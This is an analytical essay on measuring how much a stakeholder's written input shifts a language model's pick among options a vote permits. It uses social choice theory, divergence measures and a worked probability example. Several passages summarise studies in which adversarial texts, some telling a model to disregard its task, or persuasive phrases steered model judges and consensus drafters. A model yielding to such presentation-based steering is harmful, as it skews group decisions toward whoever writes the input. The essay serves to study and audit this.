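# Measuring How Far a Stakeholder Can Steer a Language Model's Choice Among Permitted Options

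## What does it mean to steer a choice within a permitted set?

Many groups make decisions in two steps. A vote or a written rule first narrows the options to those the group can accept, called the permitted set, and then a person or a system picks one of them. A language model can take the second step by reading the options and the rest of its input, then naming one. Stakeholders are parties with an interest in the choice, such as the person who proposed an option or the company that would supply it, and they may have written some of that input. The option a stakeholder wants is its target option. Steering means raising the probability that the model picks the target option while every pick stays inside the permitted set. A stakeholder can do this without breaking any rule.

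### Why a vote can return several winners

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, the first step is called a social choice correspondence. It takes the voters' rankings and returns a non-empty set of winning options, whereas a social choice function returns exactly one. Brandt and Lederer (2021) explain in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* that theorists use sets because requiring a single winner conflicts with two basic fairness conditions, anonymity (treating all voters equally) and neutrality (treating all options equally). If half the voters favour one option and half another, for example, the ballots give no basis for choosing between them. Brandt and Lederer study a correspondence called the top cycle, which returns the smallest group of options whose every member beats every option outside the group in a head-to-head majority vote. In their example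 with four voters and five options, it returns three options.

Bubboloni and Gori (2017), in *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, restate a test from their earlier work. An anonymous and neutral rule that always yields one ranking exists if and only if the number of voters shares no factor greater than 1 with n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to the number of options n. With four options, n! is 24, so the number of voters must be odd and not a multiple of three. Such a rule therefore exists for seven voters but not for nine. Even when such a rule exists, many classical rules can still tie unless there are only two options and an odd number of voters.

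The group therefore needs a tie-breaker, meaning whatever picks a single option from the permitted set. Suppose three voters rank three options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a gives the same three ballots, so a rule that uses only the ballots has no basis for preferring any of the three options. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves more generally that if even one possible input has a symmetry like this, no rule that always produces a strict ranking can treat the options alike. Such a rule has to use something from outside the data, such as a coin flip, alphabetical order or a seeding that somebody fixed in advance.

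### A list, a lottery or a model

The simplest tie-break is a fixed order, in which the group lists the options beforehand and takes whichever permitted option is highest on the list. The prompts in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark of models acting as voters, state such an order, so every voter knows how ties will be broken. Nothing anyone writes at decision time can change the result. But the rule isn't neutral, as Bubboloni and Gori point out, because the option at the top of the list wins every tie it enters. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), which compares tie-breaks for votes among language models, makes the same point about accuracy: a fixed rule such as alphabetical order can be more or less accurate than the average tied candidate simply because of the answers it tends to put first.

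A lottery avoids the favouritism. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among AI agents, the agents hold an approval vote and the program picks uniformly at random among the proposals tied for the most approvals. Some US states settle tied elections by lot. A lottery among four options gives each a probability of 0.25 regardless of what anyone has written about them, even if it is true and useful.

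A language model that reads the context is closer to a chairperson with a casting vote. It can weigh considerations that the ballots left out, which is the main argument for using one. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) proposes a related method that queries more model agents until a tie between answers resolves, and rates a random pick as only slightly inferior. The model has discretion in the sense of *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). There is nothing to decide when all the governing principles favour one response, but when they conflict, whoever chooses the response also decides which principle wins. In Feys's terms, the outside data a model brings in consists of its training and its input text, and the stakeholder wrote some of that text. Theorists usually assume that a tie-breaker works independently of the voters' preferences, but that assumption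 is in doubt once voters can write to the tie-breaker.

### How a language model picks

Suppose the prompt asks for a single letter. The model gives each letter a score, its logit, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option i and T is the temperature. A lower temperature concentrates more probability on the top option. The program then samples, drawing one letter at random according to these probabilities. The options share a total "probability mass" of 1, so a text that raises one option's probability lowers the combined probability of the others by the same amount.

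The example used from here on has four permitted options, A, B, C and D. At temperature 1, the model picks them with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. These are the baseline probabilities, which apply when the stakeholder's text is absent or neutral. D's sponsor then adds a paragraph that raises D's logit by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, D's weight grows by a factor of e² (about 7.39), from 0.10 to 0.739. The four weights now sum to 1.639, and dividing each by that sum gives the new probabilities.

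| Option | Baseline | Weight after the text | Probability after the text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.244 | −0.156 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.183 | −0.117 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.122 | −0.078 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.739 | 0.451 | +0.351 |

D has gone from the least likely option to the most likely. The shift is the change in the target option's probability caused by this text, which is 0.351. A, B and C each lose probability in proportion to what they had before. The maximum shift is the largest that any text the stakeholder is allowed to write can cause, so a single paragraph gives only a lower bound on it.

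In a real model, a paragraph praising D may also lower the logit for A, so several logits change at once. A model that reasons at length before answering has no single logit for D, so its probability of selecting D is the share of runs that end in D, whatever the reasoning. The definition of a shift still applies in both cases because it uses only the final probabilities.

### Where the stakeholder's text gets in

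A stakeholder can steer the model most directly through their own submission, when the procedure invites participants to write to the model. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this with data from a British experiment in which groups of about five people wrote opinions on policy questions and a model drafted a consensus statement. He replaced one opinion in each group with an adversarial text. Texts pushing for agreement produced it in 79.2% of cases where the original consensus had been ambiguous, against 58% where it had been disagreement. The model was easiest to move when it had no clear majority to follow, and a tied vote leaves a model in much the same position. The analogy is loose, because the models were composing a statement rather than choosing from a list, and many of the texts told the model to disregard its task, which goes well beyond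 ordinary advocacy.

The description of the option is another channel for steering the model's choice. The proposer usually writes it, and the model has to read it to know what D is, so nobody can close this channel without removing the option. A seller's product listing plays the same role in commerce.

A third way to steer a choice is through supporting documents, such as briefs, reviews, or web pages that a search tool fetches. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave model judges the facts of 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, plus one argument for each side, written by two different models acting as advocates. Each appeal resembles a permitted set of two options, since competent lawyers had defended both answers. The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would have won half the time if the advocacy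 had not affected the judge. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge.

The order of the options also affects the choice. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, again depending on the judge. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, found an extreme case while building simulated voters. When a model ranked statements by scoring them, its rankings at one reasoning setting were almost exactly the reverse of the presentation order (correlation −0.987). When the model instead picked its top and bottom few in successive rounds, the correlation was 0.043. Stakeholders seldom set the order, but they can sometimes influence it by submitting early or choosing a name that sorts near the top.

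### Why checking the output does not help

A natural safeguard is a program that checks whether the model's pick belongs to the permitted set. In the running example, every pick passes with or without the sponsor's paragraph, even though over 1,000 decisions D would win about 100 times without the paragraph and about 451 times with it. Recording which option won adds little in a single case, because D would win one time in ten even without the paragraph. The shift can be seen only by comparing the distribution of picks with the paragraph to the distribution without it.

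Steering can matter even though the group approved all four options, because a group can permit several options without its members being indifferent among them. In the three-voter cycle above, all three options are tied, but whichever one the model picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative. If it picks a, for example, two voters rank c higher, so they have good reason to care who influenced the pick. The check is still worth running because it keeps an unapproved option E from winning, but it doesn't limit steering among A, B, C and D.

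### Reasons and presentation

A shift in the model's choice can be justified. Suppose the sponsor's paragraph truthfully says that D costs half as much as A, and the model had no other way of knowing. A good tie-breaker would take this into account, and the case for using a model instead of a lottery rests on its doing so. This is legitimate responsiveness, because the text gives reasons that bear on the choice. Steering by presentation is a shift caused by wording, tone, language or position while the reasons stay the same. Either kind of shift could raise D from 0.10 to 0.451, so the number alone can't distinguish them. Suttle and Lillis describe the same tension in judges, who should be open to persuasion but not unduly so.

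To separate them, an experimenter has to hold one fixed and vary the other. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) changed only the language of the material that model judges compared, which flipped 10.7% to 14.4% of their preferences. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) embedded persuasive phrases in solutions to mathematics problems. All 14 model judges were susceptible, often giving inflated scores to wrong solutions. Because the problems have known answers, we can tell that the higher scores did not reflect greater correctness.

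A choice within a permitted set is open because there is no answer key. Suttle and Lillis had the same difficulty with their split appeals, so they tested the role of content indirectly. They gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case, reasoning that these hints should help if content drives persuasion. In all eight match-ups between an advocate with the summary and the same advocate without it, the informed version won more often, though only one of the differences was statistically significant on its own. Content therefore has some effect, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of a strong advocate's advantage comes from content and how much from style.

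### Measurements on sets that a vote produced

No published experiment appears to have let a stakeholder write to a model that picks from a set returned by a vote, then measured how much the model's choice shifts. The closest is *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026). Two users rate five options, and Du selects ratings for which two standard rules pick different winners. One rule picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other picks the option that leaves the less satisfied user best off. Both winners are defensible, so together they make a small permitted set.

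Du told three models to choose for themselves a reasonable way of combining the ratings. On 600 synthetic cases, GPT-5.6 Sol picked something other than the two winners once, Qwen 3.6 Plus five times and Claude Sonnet 5 fifteen times. Checking only whether each pick was one of the two winners would have passed nearly every pick, but it would have missed how differently the models chose between them. The highest-total winner made up 79.2% of GPT's picks, 81.0% of Qwen's and 52.8% of Claude's.

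Du also compared this explicit delegation with a plain request that did not mention who should choose the rule. When both answers fell inside the permitted set, the highest-total share was 13.8 points lower with delegation for GPT, but 8.5 points higher for Claude and 22.3 points higher for Qwen. Qwen's change was 24.9 points when real film ratings replaced the synthetic ones. The delegating prompt also asked for a short explanation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of delegation.

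Some of the variation in picks is random. Repeating an identical prompt changed the pick in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 20.4% for Claude and 10.0% for Qwen. Presenting the same numbers as a choice of restaurant changed it in 15.2%, 20.0% and 17.6% of cases, which for Claude is no more often than a rerun did. No interested party wrote any of these prompts, and Du did not search for the most effective one, so the 25 points show how much an incidental change of wording can matter. A motivated author might steer the choice further, or might find that advocating for one option works less well than changing the instructions.

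Chooi and colleagues had a GPT model choose a consensus statement from a list of 20 or 100, sometimes with simulated voters' rankings attached. They scored each choice against the proportional veto core, a set of options that no coalition of voters is large and united enough to block. On the topic of the US Electoral College, 77.5% of the picks from 20 statements fell in the core or within 0.01 of it when the model was given only the statements, and 45% did when it was also given the rankings, so extra text changed the picks here too. But the score measures how close a pick is to the core, not which statements in the core the model favours, and no one in the experiment was writing on behalf of a statement.

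## Which number captures how much probability has moved?

The sponsor's paragraph in the running example raised D from 0.10 to 0.451, a shift of 0.351. Statisticians have many other measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, and two measures can rank the effects of the same two texts in opposite orders. Gibbs and Su (2002) review ten of them in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* and suggest asking, among other things, whether a measure's interpretation suits the problem. In the formulas below, $p_i$ is the baseline probability of option i and $q_i$ is its probability after the model has read the text.

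### Differences in probability

The shift is $q_D - p_D$. It has a sign, so a paragraph that puts the model off D scores below zero.

Total variation distance takes in all the options at once:

$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Ignoring signs, the four changes in the example are 0.156, 0.117, 0.078 and 0.351. They sum to 0.702, and half of that is 0.351. Halving the sum corrects for double counting, since probability that moves from A to D appears in it twice.

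Total variation distance is also the largest change in the probability of any group of options. In the example only D gained, so that group is D alone and the distance equals the shift. Suppose instead that the paragraph had moved the model's probabilities to 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30. D's shift would be 0.20, but the distance would be 0.30 because C gained as well. The shift can be much smaller than the distance, but it can't be larger.

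Gibbs and Su give an example with ten outcomes that applies directly here. Ten permitted options each start with probability 0.1. One text raises a single option to 0.6, leaves four at 0.1 and reduces the other five to 0. Another text raises five options, including that one, to 0.2 each and reduces the rest to 0. The total variation distance is 0.5 in both cases, but if a stakeholder wants the option that the first text raised, its probability rises by 0.5 with the first text and only 0.1 with the second.

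Total variation distance is also the share of pairs that still disagree when each run that includes the text is matched with one that omits it so that the picks agree as often as possible. In the example, this share is 35.1%. Experimenters often count flips instead, running the prompt once with the text and once without it and recording whether the pick changed. With independent runs, the picks in the example would differ 77.8% of the time, but two runs of the unchanged baseline prompt would already differ 70% of the time. Du's reruns also showed this effect on a smaller scale. A flip rate therefore means little until the rate from baseline reruns is subtracted, and even then it doesn't measure how much probability has moved.

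### Ratios of probability

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares probabilities by dividing them:

$$KL(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. D is 4.51 times as likely after the paragraph, so it contributes 0.451 × ln 4.51, or 0.679. A, B and C become less likely, and their contributions sum to −0.271, so the total is 0.408 nats. Swapping p and q gives 0.294 nats instead.

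$KL(q\|p)$ grows when a stakeholder's text raises the probability of an option that the baseline had almost ruled out, whereas $KL(p\|q)$ grows when the text nearly eliminates an option that the baseline favoured. If the baseline probability is exactly zero, any increase makes $KL(q\|p)$ infinite. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses both directions to compare collections of prompts.

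KL divergence is more useful to an auditor than to a sponsor. Suppose the auditor knows both distributions, watches picks made with the paragraph in place, and asks whether they could have come from the baseline. Each pick adds on average 0.408 nats of evidence that they did not. Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3 nats, so seven or eight picks are usually enough. A known KL divergence also limits the total variation distance, which is at most the square root of half the divergence, by an inequality that Gibbs and Su list. A divergence of 0.294 nats gives a limit of 0.383, a little above the true distance of 0.351.

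A cruder measure is the largest log-ratio, the biggest value of $|\ln(q_i/p_i)|$ for any option. Here it is 1.51, the value for D, whose probability changed by the greatest factor. Gibbs and Su describe a related measure called separation distance, which in one direction is the largest fraction of its probability that any option loses. A, B and C each lose 39%, which is probably the figure their sponsors would want to know.

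The change in log-odds looks at the target option alone:

$$\ln\frac{q_D}{1-q_D} - \ln\frac{p_D}{1-p_D}$$

D's log-odds go from −2.20 to −0.20, a change of 2.0, which is the amount the paragraph added to D's logit. The two amounts are equal at temperature 1 whenever the text doesn't change the other logits. The change in log-odds therefore measures how strongly the text affected the option, while the shift in probability also depends on the starting point. Adding 2 to an option's logit raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.069, from 0.50 to 0.881, or from 0.95 to 0.993.

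Many studies of language models prefer Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$JS(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence for the running example is 0.082 nats. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this measure to compare a model's next-word probabilities with and without cues about who the user is. The reasons given are that it is symmetric, can't exceed ln 2 (0.693 nats), and stays finite when a word is likely under one prompt and nearly impossible under the other. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) computes it for pairs of prompts that differ, for example, in whether they include a persona, then reports the mean over many pairs.

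Those are good reasons to use the Jensen-Shannon divergence for comparing whole vocabularies, but they matter less for a permitted set of four. The measure also has no sign, so a paragraph that backfired could score as high as one that worked. It does have an exact meaning. If a fair coin toss decides whether the model sees the paragraph, the divergence is the amount of information one pick gives about the result of the toss, here 0.118 bits.

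### Where the measures disagree

The table adds two other moves to the running example. In one, a text raises the probability of a rare option from 0.001 to 0.01. In the other, a text raises the probability of an option from 0.45 to 0.55. In both, the remaining options keep their proportions to one another.

| Measure | D: 0.10 to 0.451 | Rare option: 0.001 to 0.01 | Even contest: 0.45 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
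| Shift | 0.351 | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| Total variation distance | 0.351 | 0.009 | 0.100 |
| $KL(q\|p)$, nats | 0.408 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| $KL(p\|q)$, nats | 0.294 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| Jensen-Shannon, nats | 0.082 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Largest log-ratio | 1.51 | 2.30 | 0.20 |
| Change in log-odds | 2.00 | 2.31 | 0.40 |

The rare option's text has the largest effect of the three when measured by log-ratio or log-odds, but the smallest when measured by shift, about 39 times smaller than that of the sponsor's paragraph. Both rankings are valid. A supplier whose whole income comes from the rare option sees its sales grow tenfold, which amounts to 9,000 extra sales over a million decisions, but a group making one decision will almost certainly never notice the change.

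For a question about who wins, the number to report is the shift in probability, together with the baseline. A shift of 0.10 takes a much stronger push from a baseline of 0.001 than from 0.45. A ratio such as "ten times more likely" is nearly useless without a baseline. Log-odds are the better scale for comparing the texts themselves when their target options start from different probabilities.

None of these measures accounts for how similar the options are. Moving probability from C to D counts as much as moving it to a very different option, even if C and D are nearly the same proposal. Wasserstein distance includes similarity by multiplying each amount of probability moved by the distance between the two options. It is the smallest total of these products over all the ways of turning one distribution into the other.

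Let A, B, C and D be grants of \$10,000, \$20,000, \$30,000 and \$40,000. D gained 0.156 of probability from A, 0.117 from B and 0.078 from C. Multiplying each amount by the difference between the two grants and adding the results gives a Wasserstein distance of about \$7,800, which is also the rise in the average grant. If D were a \$21,000 grant, the same shift would give only about \$2,530. Gibbs and Su prove that for a finite set the Wasserstein distance lies between the total variation distance multiplied by the smallest gap between options and the total variation distance multiplied by the largest. For the original four grants, these bounds are roughly \$3,500 and \$10,500. The measure needs distances that everyone accepts, which exist for sums of money but not for four job candidates.

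### What the maximum is taken over

Written as a formula, the maximum shift for D is

$$\Delta_D = \max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \left[\, q_t(D) - p(D) \,\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts the stakeholder is allowed to write, and $q_t(D)$ is D's probability after the model reads text t. Papers that report that a model "can move by 35 points" often don't specify several choices that are explicit in this formula.

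$\Delta_D$ covers only one target, D. A large $\Delta_D$ doesn't show whether anyone could raise A's probability as much. A starts at 0.40, so it can gain at most 0.60, while D can gain up to 0.90. D's sponsor cares only about D, but an auditor who doesn't yet know who will be writing should compute the maximum gain a writer can produce for each option and look at the largest.

It also measures from the baseline. Suppose a rival could write a paragraph that lowers D's logit by 2, which would reduce D's probability to 0.015. The distance from the worst text to the best is then 0.436, compared with 0.351 from the baseline to the best. The larger figure correctly measures how much a slot in the prompt can change D's probability, whoever fills it. But it overstates the sponsor's power, because it includes the ability to make D less likely, which the sponsor has no wish to use.

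And it takes the best text, where much of the literature on prompt sensitivity takes the average one. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, define the sensitivity of a model at an input x as

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Pi}\left[\, D\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,x')\big) \right]$$

In this formula, D is any suitable divergence, not option D, and Π is a probability distribution over small changes to the input. In their experiments, Π is 50% paraphrases, 30% minor edits such as swapped synonyms, and 20% changes that a simple search picked for their effect. They give two reasons for averaging: sampling can estimate an average, and an average describes typical behaviour, which tells an operator more about failure rates in ordinary use.

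Both reasons are sound when nobody is choosing the wording on purpose, but a stakeholder is. If 99 of 100 permissible paragraphs move D by 0.01 and one moves it by 0.351, the average is 0.013, but a stakeholder who tries all 100 will submit the one that produces the maximum. Hiremath and Hiremath find that four sampled variations are enough to rank inputs almost as a much larger sample would (a rank correlation of 0.93). In the example above, four random draws would include the effective paragraph only about 4% of the time. Hiremath and Hiremath also acknowledge that the result depends on Π and that no universal choice of Π exists. A stakeholder's paragraph would usually fall outside Π anyway, because it adds reasons and Π contains only changes that preserve the meaning.

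The distinction also affects their main theorem, which sets an upper limit on a model's risk under the worst variation. The first version of the limit correctly uses the largest divergence. The second version, which their training method relies on, uses the average instead. The average is never larger than the maximum and is usually smaller, so a limit that holds with the maximum may not hold with the average. In the hundred-paragraph example, the second version would use 0.013 instead of 0.351. The score may still help predict ordinary errors, which is what their experiments test, but it provides no guarantee against an adversary.

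The maximum depends heavily on which texts $\mathcal{T}$ includes, and nobody can test them all, so the accuracy of a measured value depends on how good the search was. An estimate from a finite number of runs also tends to be too high, because the text with the highest score often got it partly by chance. An index of how steerable a model is can likewise use the average or the maximum, and an index that uses one is not comparable with an index that uses the other.

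### Control in every direction

Channel capacity rates a whole collection of texts together. It comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The stakeholder's slot in the prompt acts as the input of a noisy line, the model's pick acts as the output, and the capacity is the number of bits that can get through per use:

$$C = \max_{w} I(\text{text};\,\text{pick})$$

The weights w are how often a sender uses each text. I is the mutual information, the average KL divergence from each text's pick distribution to the mixture of them all. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain how researchers apply the same quantity, under the name empowerment, to an agent's actions and what the agent later senses. When every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach. A stakeholder who could force any of the four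 options would have log₂ 4, or 2 bits. One who could only decide whether to push D would have two texts to choose between, and so at most 1 bit, even if the push always worked.

When outcomes are uncertain, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum. It starts with equal weights on the texts. It then computes the KL divergence from each text's pick distribution to the current mixture, raises the weights of the texts with the largest divergences, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and repeats until the weights settle. For the sponsor's paragraph against the neutral text, they settle at about 46% and 54%. The capacity is only 0.119 bits, even though the sponsor's paragraph more than quadruples D's chances. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which keeps the weights equal, is nearly the same at 0.118 bits.

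Capacity and shift differ most clearly when two stakeholders can raise D's probability by the same amount. Suppose all four options start at 0.25. One stakeholder can add 2 only to D's logit, while the other can add 2 to the logit of any one option. Each can raise D to 0.711, a shift of 0.461, but the first has a capacity of 0.16 bits and the second 0.68 bits. This difference doesn't matter to the stakeholders if both want D, but it matters a good deal to a group deciding how much discretion to hand over before it knows what the writer will want.

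The result also depends on how finely the observer records the outcome. Someone who records only "D" or "not D" cannot measure more than 1 bit, even for a stakeholder with complete control. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which uses empowerment to compare physical systems, therefore recommends that researchers report this resolution and keep it the same across the systems they compare.

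Security researchers Clarkson and Schneider define a similar measure, contamination, in *Quantification of Integrity*. It is the information about untrusted inputs that a user could learn from a program's trusted inputs and outputs. Here, the permitted set would be a trusted input, the sponsor's paragraph an untrusted input, and the model's pick a trusted output. Clarkson and Schneider define contamination both for a single run and as an expectation over runs, and they equate its maximum with channel capacity.

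Expected contamination is zero for a sponsor who submits the same paragraph every time, because the pick then gives no information about which text went in. The shift is still 0.351, so the expected version misses this kind of advocacy. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses an average of this kind. Its "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between a language-model agent's actions and later states under the agent's actual behaviour, averaged over the situations the agent meets. This suits the paper's aim of measuring capability without a predefined goal, but as a measure of a stakeholder's power it would miss stakeholders who always submit the same text.

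Taking the maximum over w avoids the gap, but no sponsor would submit the neutral text 54% of the time, as the maximising weights require. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about a person whom a robot assists, where the maximising behaviour is used to score a situation and does not predict what the person will do. The bits describe how reliably someone could send messages over many uses, which has little value for a stakeholder with one decision to win.

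### Usable information and nudges aimed at machines

All of these measures require running the model with and without the text. This is often impossible in a live market, because nobody kept the neutral version of each product description. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, propose a measure that uses only the texts and the decisions. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without materially worsening the choice for humans. It removes no options, so it closely resembles steering within a permitted set.

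Their unit is usable information, the amount by which a text helps a particular kind of predictor guess a decision:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\,|\,X)$$

X is the text, Y is the decision and $\mathcal V$ is a family of predictors, such as every function one language model could learn. The two H terms are the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any predictor in the family can reach, first without the text and then with it. Ordinary mutual information doesn't depend on the predictor's limits. Encrypting a sentence doesn't change its mutual information with its French translation, but a translator who can't break the code can no longer use any of that information.

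The measure also has a version for a single case, $\log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$, which compares the probabilities a predictor assigns to the actual decision y with and without the text x. If the predictor gave D a probability of 0.451 with the text and 0.10 without it, a pick of D would score 2.17 bits. A pick of A would score −0.71 bits, because the text lowered the predictor's probability for A.

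To apply this, Frey and Ethayarajh collected more than six million listings from Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. About 1.06 million dated from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-5-mini read listings and decided whether to select each one. For each period, the researchers trained one copy of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict these decisions from the listing text and another to predict them without any input. Listings from before the release held 0.645 bits of usable information about the decision. Later listings held 0.143 bits more. The largest possible increase was 0.355 bits, because a balanced yes-or-no decision contains only 1 bit.

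The increase was 0.117 bits after controlling for price, reviews and similar attributes. Rewording the old listings with GPT-5-mini produced an increase of only 0.018 bits, so machine-written prose doesn't seem to explain the increase. Standardised drug descriptions showed no increase. In a test with human readers, the change was −0.015 bits, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data are observational, and Frey and Ethayarajh do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it.

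As the Etsy researchers note, more usable information does not mean a higher chance of selection. Suppose an agent selects every listing with probability 0.5, whatever the text. The text then holds 0 bits of usable information. If new wording makes the agent certain to select half the listings and reject the rest, the text holds 1 bit, but the selection rate is still 0.5. The selection rate can also change while the information stays the same. If every seller adds a phrase that raises the probability of selection from 0.5 to 0.95, each listing gains 0.45, but the text still holds 0 bits because it doesn't help predict which listings will be selected. The Etsy study could not have detected such a change, because the researchers balanced selected and rejected listings before measuring.

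In theory the measure can account for direction if the designer of a nudge sets Y to the decision they want the machine to make. The Etsy study had no data on what sellers wanted, so it used the decisions that GPT-5-mini made, and its results don't distinguish direction. The words that made those decisions most predictable include "scarce" and also "junk", which made rejection easier to predict.

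## When does the power to move probability give someone a reason to manipulate?

Moving probability is worth the effort only if the stakeholder cares enough about the result. Suppose they assign each option i a utility $u_i$, a number for how much they value it, and judge a set of probabilities by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by probability. The gain from a text is then

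$$\text{gain} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,u_i$$

Total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves, limits this gain. At best, all of that probability moves from the option the stakeholder likes least to the one they like most. Therefore

$$\text{gain} \le TV(p,q)\,\times\,(u_{\max} - u_{\min})$$

In the running example, suppose D's sponsor values A, B, C and D at 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The paragraph raises the sponsor's expected utility from 0.26 to 0.548, a gain of about 0.29. This is below the bound of 0.351 because some of the probability D gained came from B and C, which the sponsor values more than A. If D is worth \$50,000 more to the sponsor than A, and the other values scale to match, the paragraph is worth about \$14,400 to the sponsor. No text that moves the same amount of probability could be worth more than about \$17,500.

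The shift in D's probability alone would not bound the sponsor's gain. A text that moved all of A's 0.40 to C would leave D at 0.10, yet the sponsor would gain 0.20. *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* (2023) uses the same kind of inequality to limit how much a participant's expected value changes when the distribution of the other participants' types changes.

The discussion so far has not involved lying. But a stakeholder who also votes can influence both which options are permitted and which one the model picks, and these two kinds of influence interact.

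### A lie that pays only with steering

Suppose four voters rank A, B and D, and C isn't standing. They use a positional rule, which gives each option points for its place on each ballot and puts every option with the highest total in the permitted set. *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori, 2025) analyses rules of this type. Here first place earns 3 points, second place 2 and last place 0.

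Three of the voters rank the options B-D-A, B-A-D and A-D-B. The fourth values D at 1, B at 0.6 and A at 0, so their honest ballot is D-B-A.

| | A | B | D | Permitted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the other three voters | 5 | 6 | 4 | |
| Total with the honest ballot D-B-A | 5 | 8 | 7 | {B} |
| Total with the false ballot D-A-B | 7 | 6 | 7 | {A, D} |

An honest ballot gives the fourth voter B for certain, which is worth 0.6 to them. The false ballot moves two points from B to A, which lowers B but ties the voter's worst option with their best. None of the other four possible ballots gets D into the permitted set, so the voter need only consider these two.

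If a fair coin breaks the tie, the lie is worth 0.5 to the voter, less than the 0.6 from honesty. In general, the lie is worth the probability that D is picked from {A, D}, so the voter gains by lying once that probability exceeds 0.6. If A and D start out equally likely, the voter needs a text that adds just over 0.405 to D's logit, about a fifth of what the sponsor's paragraph adds. The whole paragraph raises D's probability to 0.881, which makes the lie worth 0.281 more than honesty.

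In the running example, the model initially gives A four times the probability of D. If the logits stay the same when the other options are removed from the list, D's probability without the paragraph is 0.20, and lying would be a bad mistake. With the paragraph, D's probability is 0.649, and lying is worthwhile. A's sponsor can undo this by also adding 2 to A's logit, which returns D's probability to 0.20.

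Steering has now changed which options are permitted, as well as the choice among them. B was the first choice of two of the four voters and would have won outright, but it is no longer in the permitted set. Checking the output doesn't reveal this either, because A and D did tie on the ballots cast.

The utility bound extends to this case. Let δ be the largest total variation distance that the voter's text can produce in any permitted set, and scale the voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Steering adds at most δ to the value of a lie. It can't reduce the value of honesty, because the voter can always leave the text neutral. So

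$$\text{gain from lying with steering} \le \text{gain from lying without it} + \delta$$

In the even contest, the voter loses 0.1 by lying without steering, and the paragraph moves the probability by 0.381, so the net gain is the 0.281 above. If no text could move the probability by more than 0.1, this voter would have no reason to lie.

*The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) names such a guarantee, calling a mechanism ε-approximately strategyproof if no participant can gain more than ε in expected utility by misreporting their preferences. At ε = 0 the mechanism is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. The definition is useful only if utilities have fixed limits, because otherwise doubling every utility would double the gain. A procedure that is strategyproof with a neutral tie-breaker is therefore at worst δ-approximately strategyproof with a steerable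 one. Differential privacy, which caps δ in advance, yields approximate truthfulness by similar reasoning.

### How theorists judge rules that return sets

For a social choice correspondence, theorists usually ask whether a voter can get a better set of options by lying. But the voter has ranked only single options. A preference extension derives preferences over sets from that ranking, and Brandt and Brill (2011) compare several in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Strategyproofness of Irresolute Social Choice Functions*.

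Kelly's extension is the most cautious of those studied. A voter prefers one set to another only if everything in the first is at least as good as everything in the second. A voter who ranks the options a-b-c therefore prefers {a} to {b, c}. Kelly's extension doesn't rank {a, b} against {a, b, c}, because the tie-breaker might pick b from the smaller set and a from the larger.

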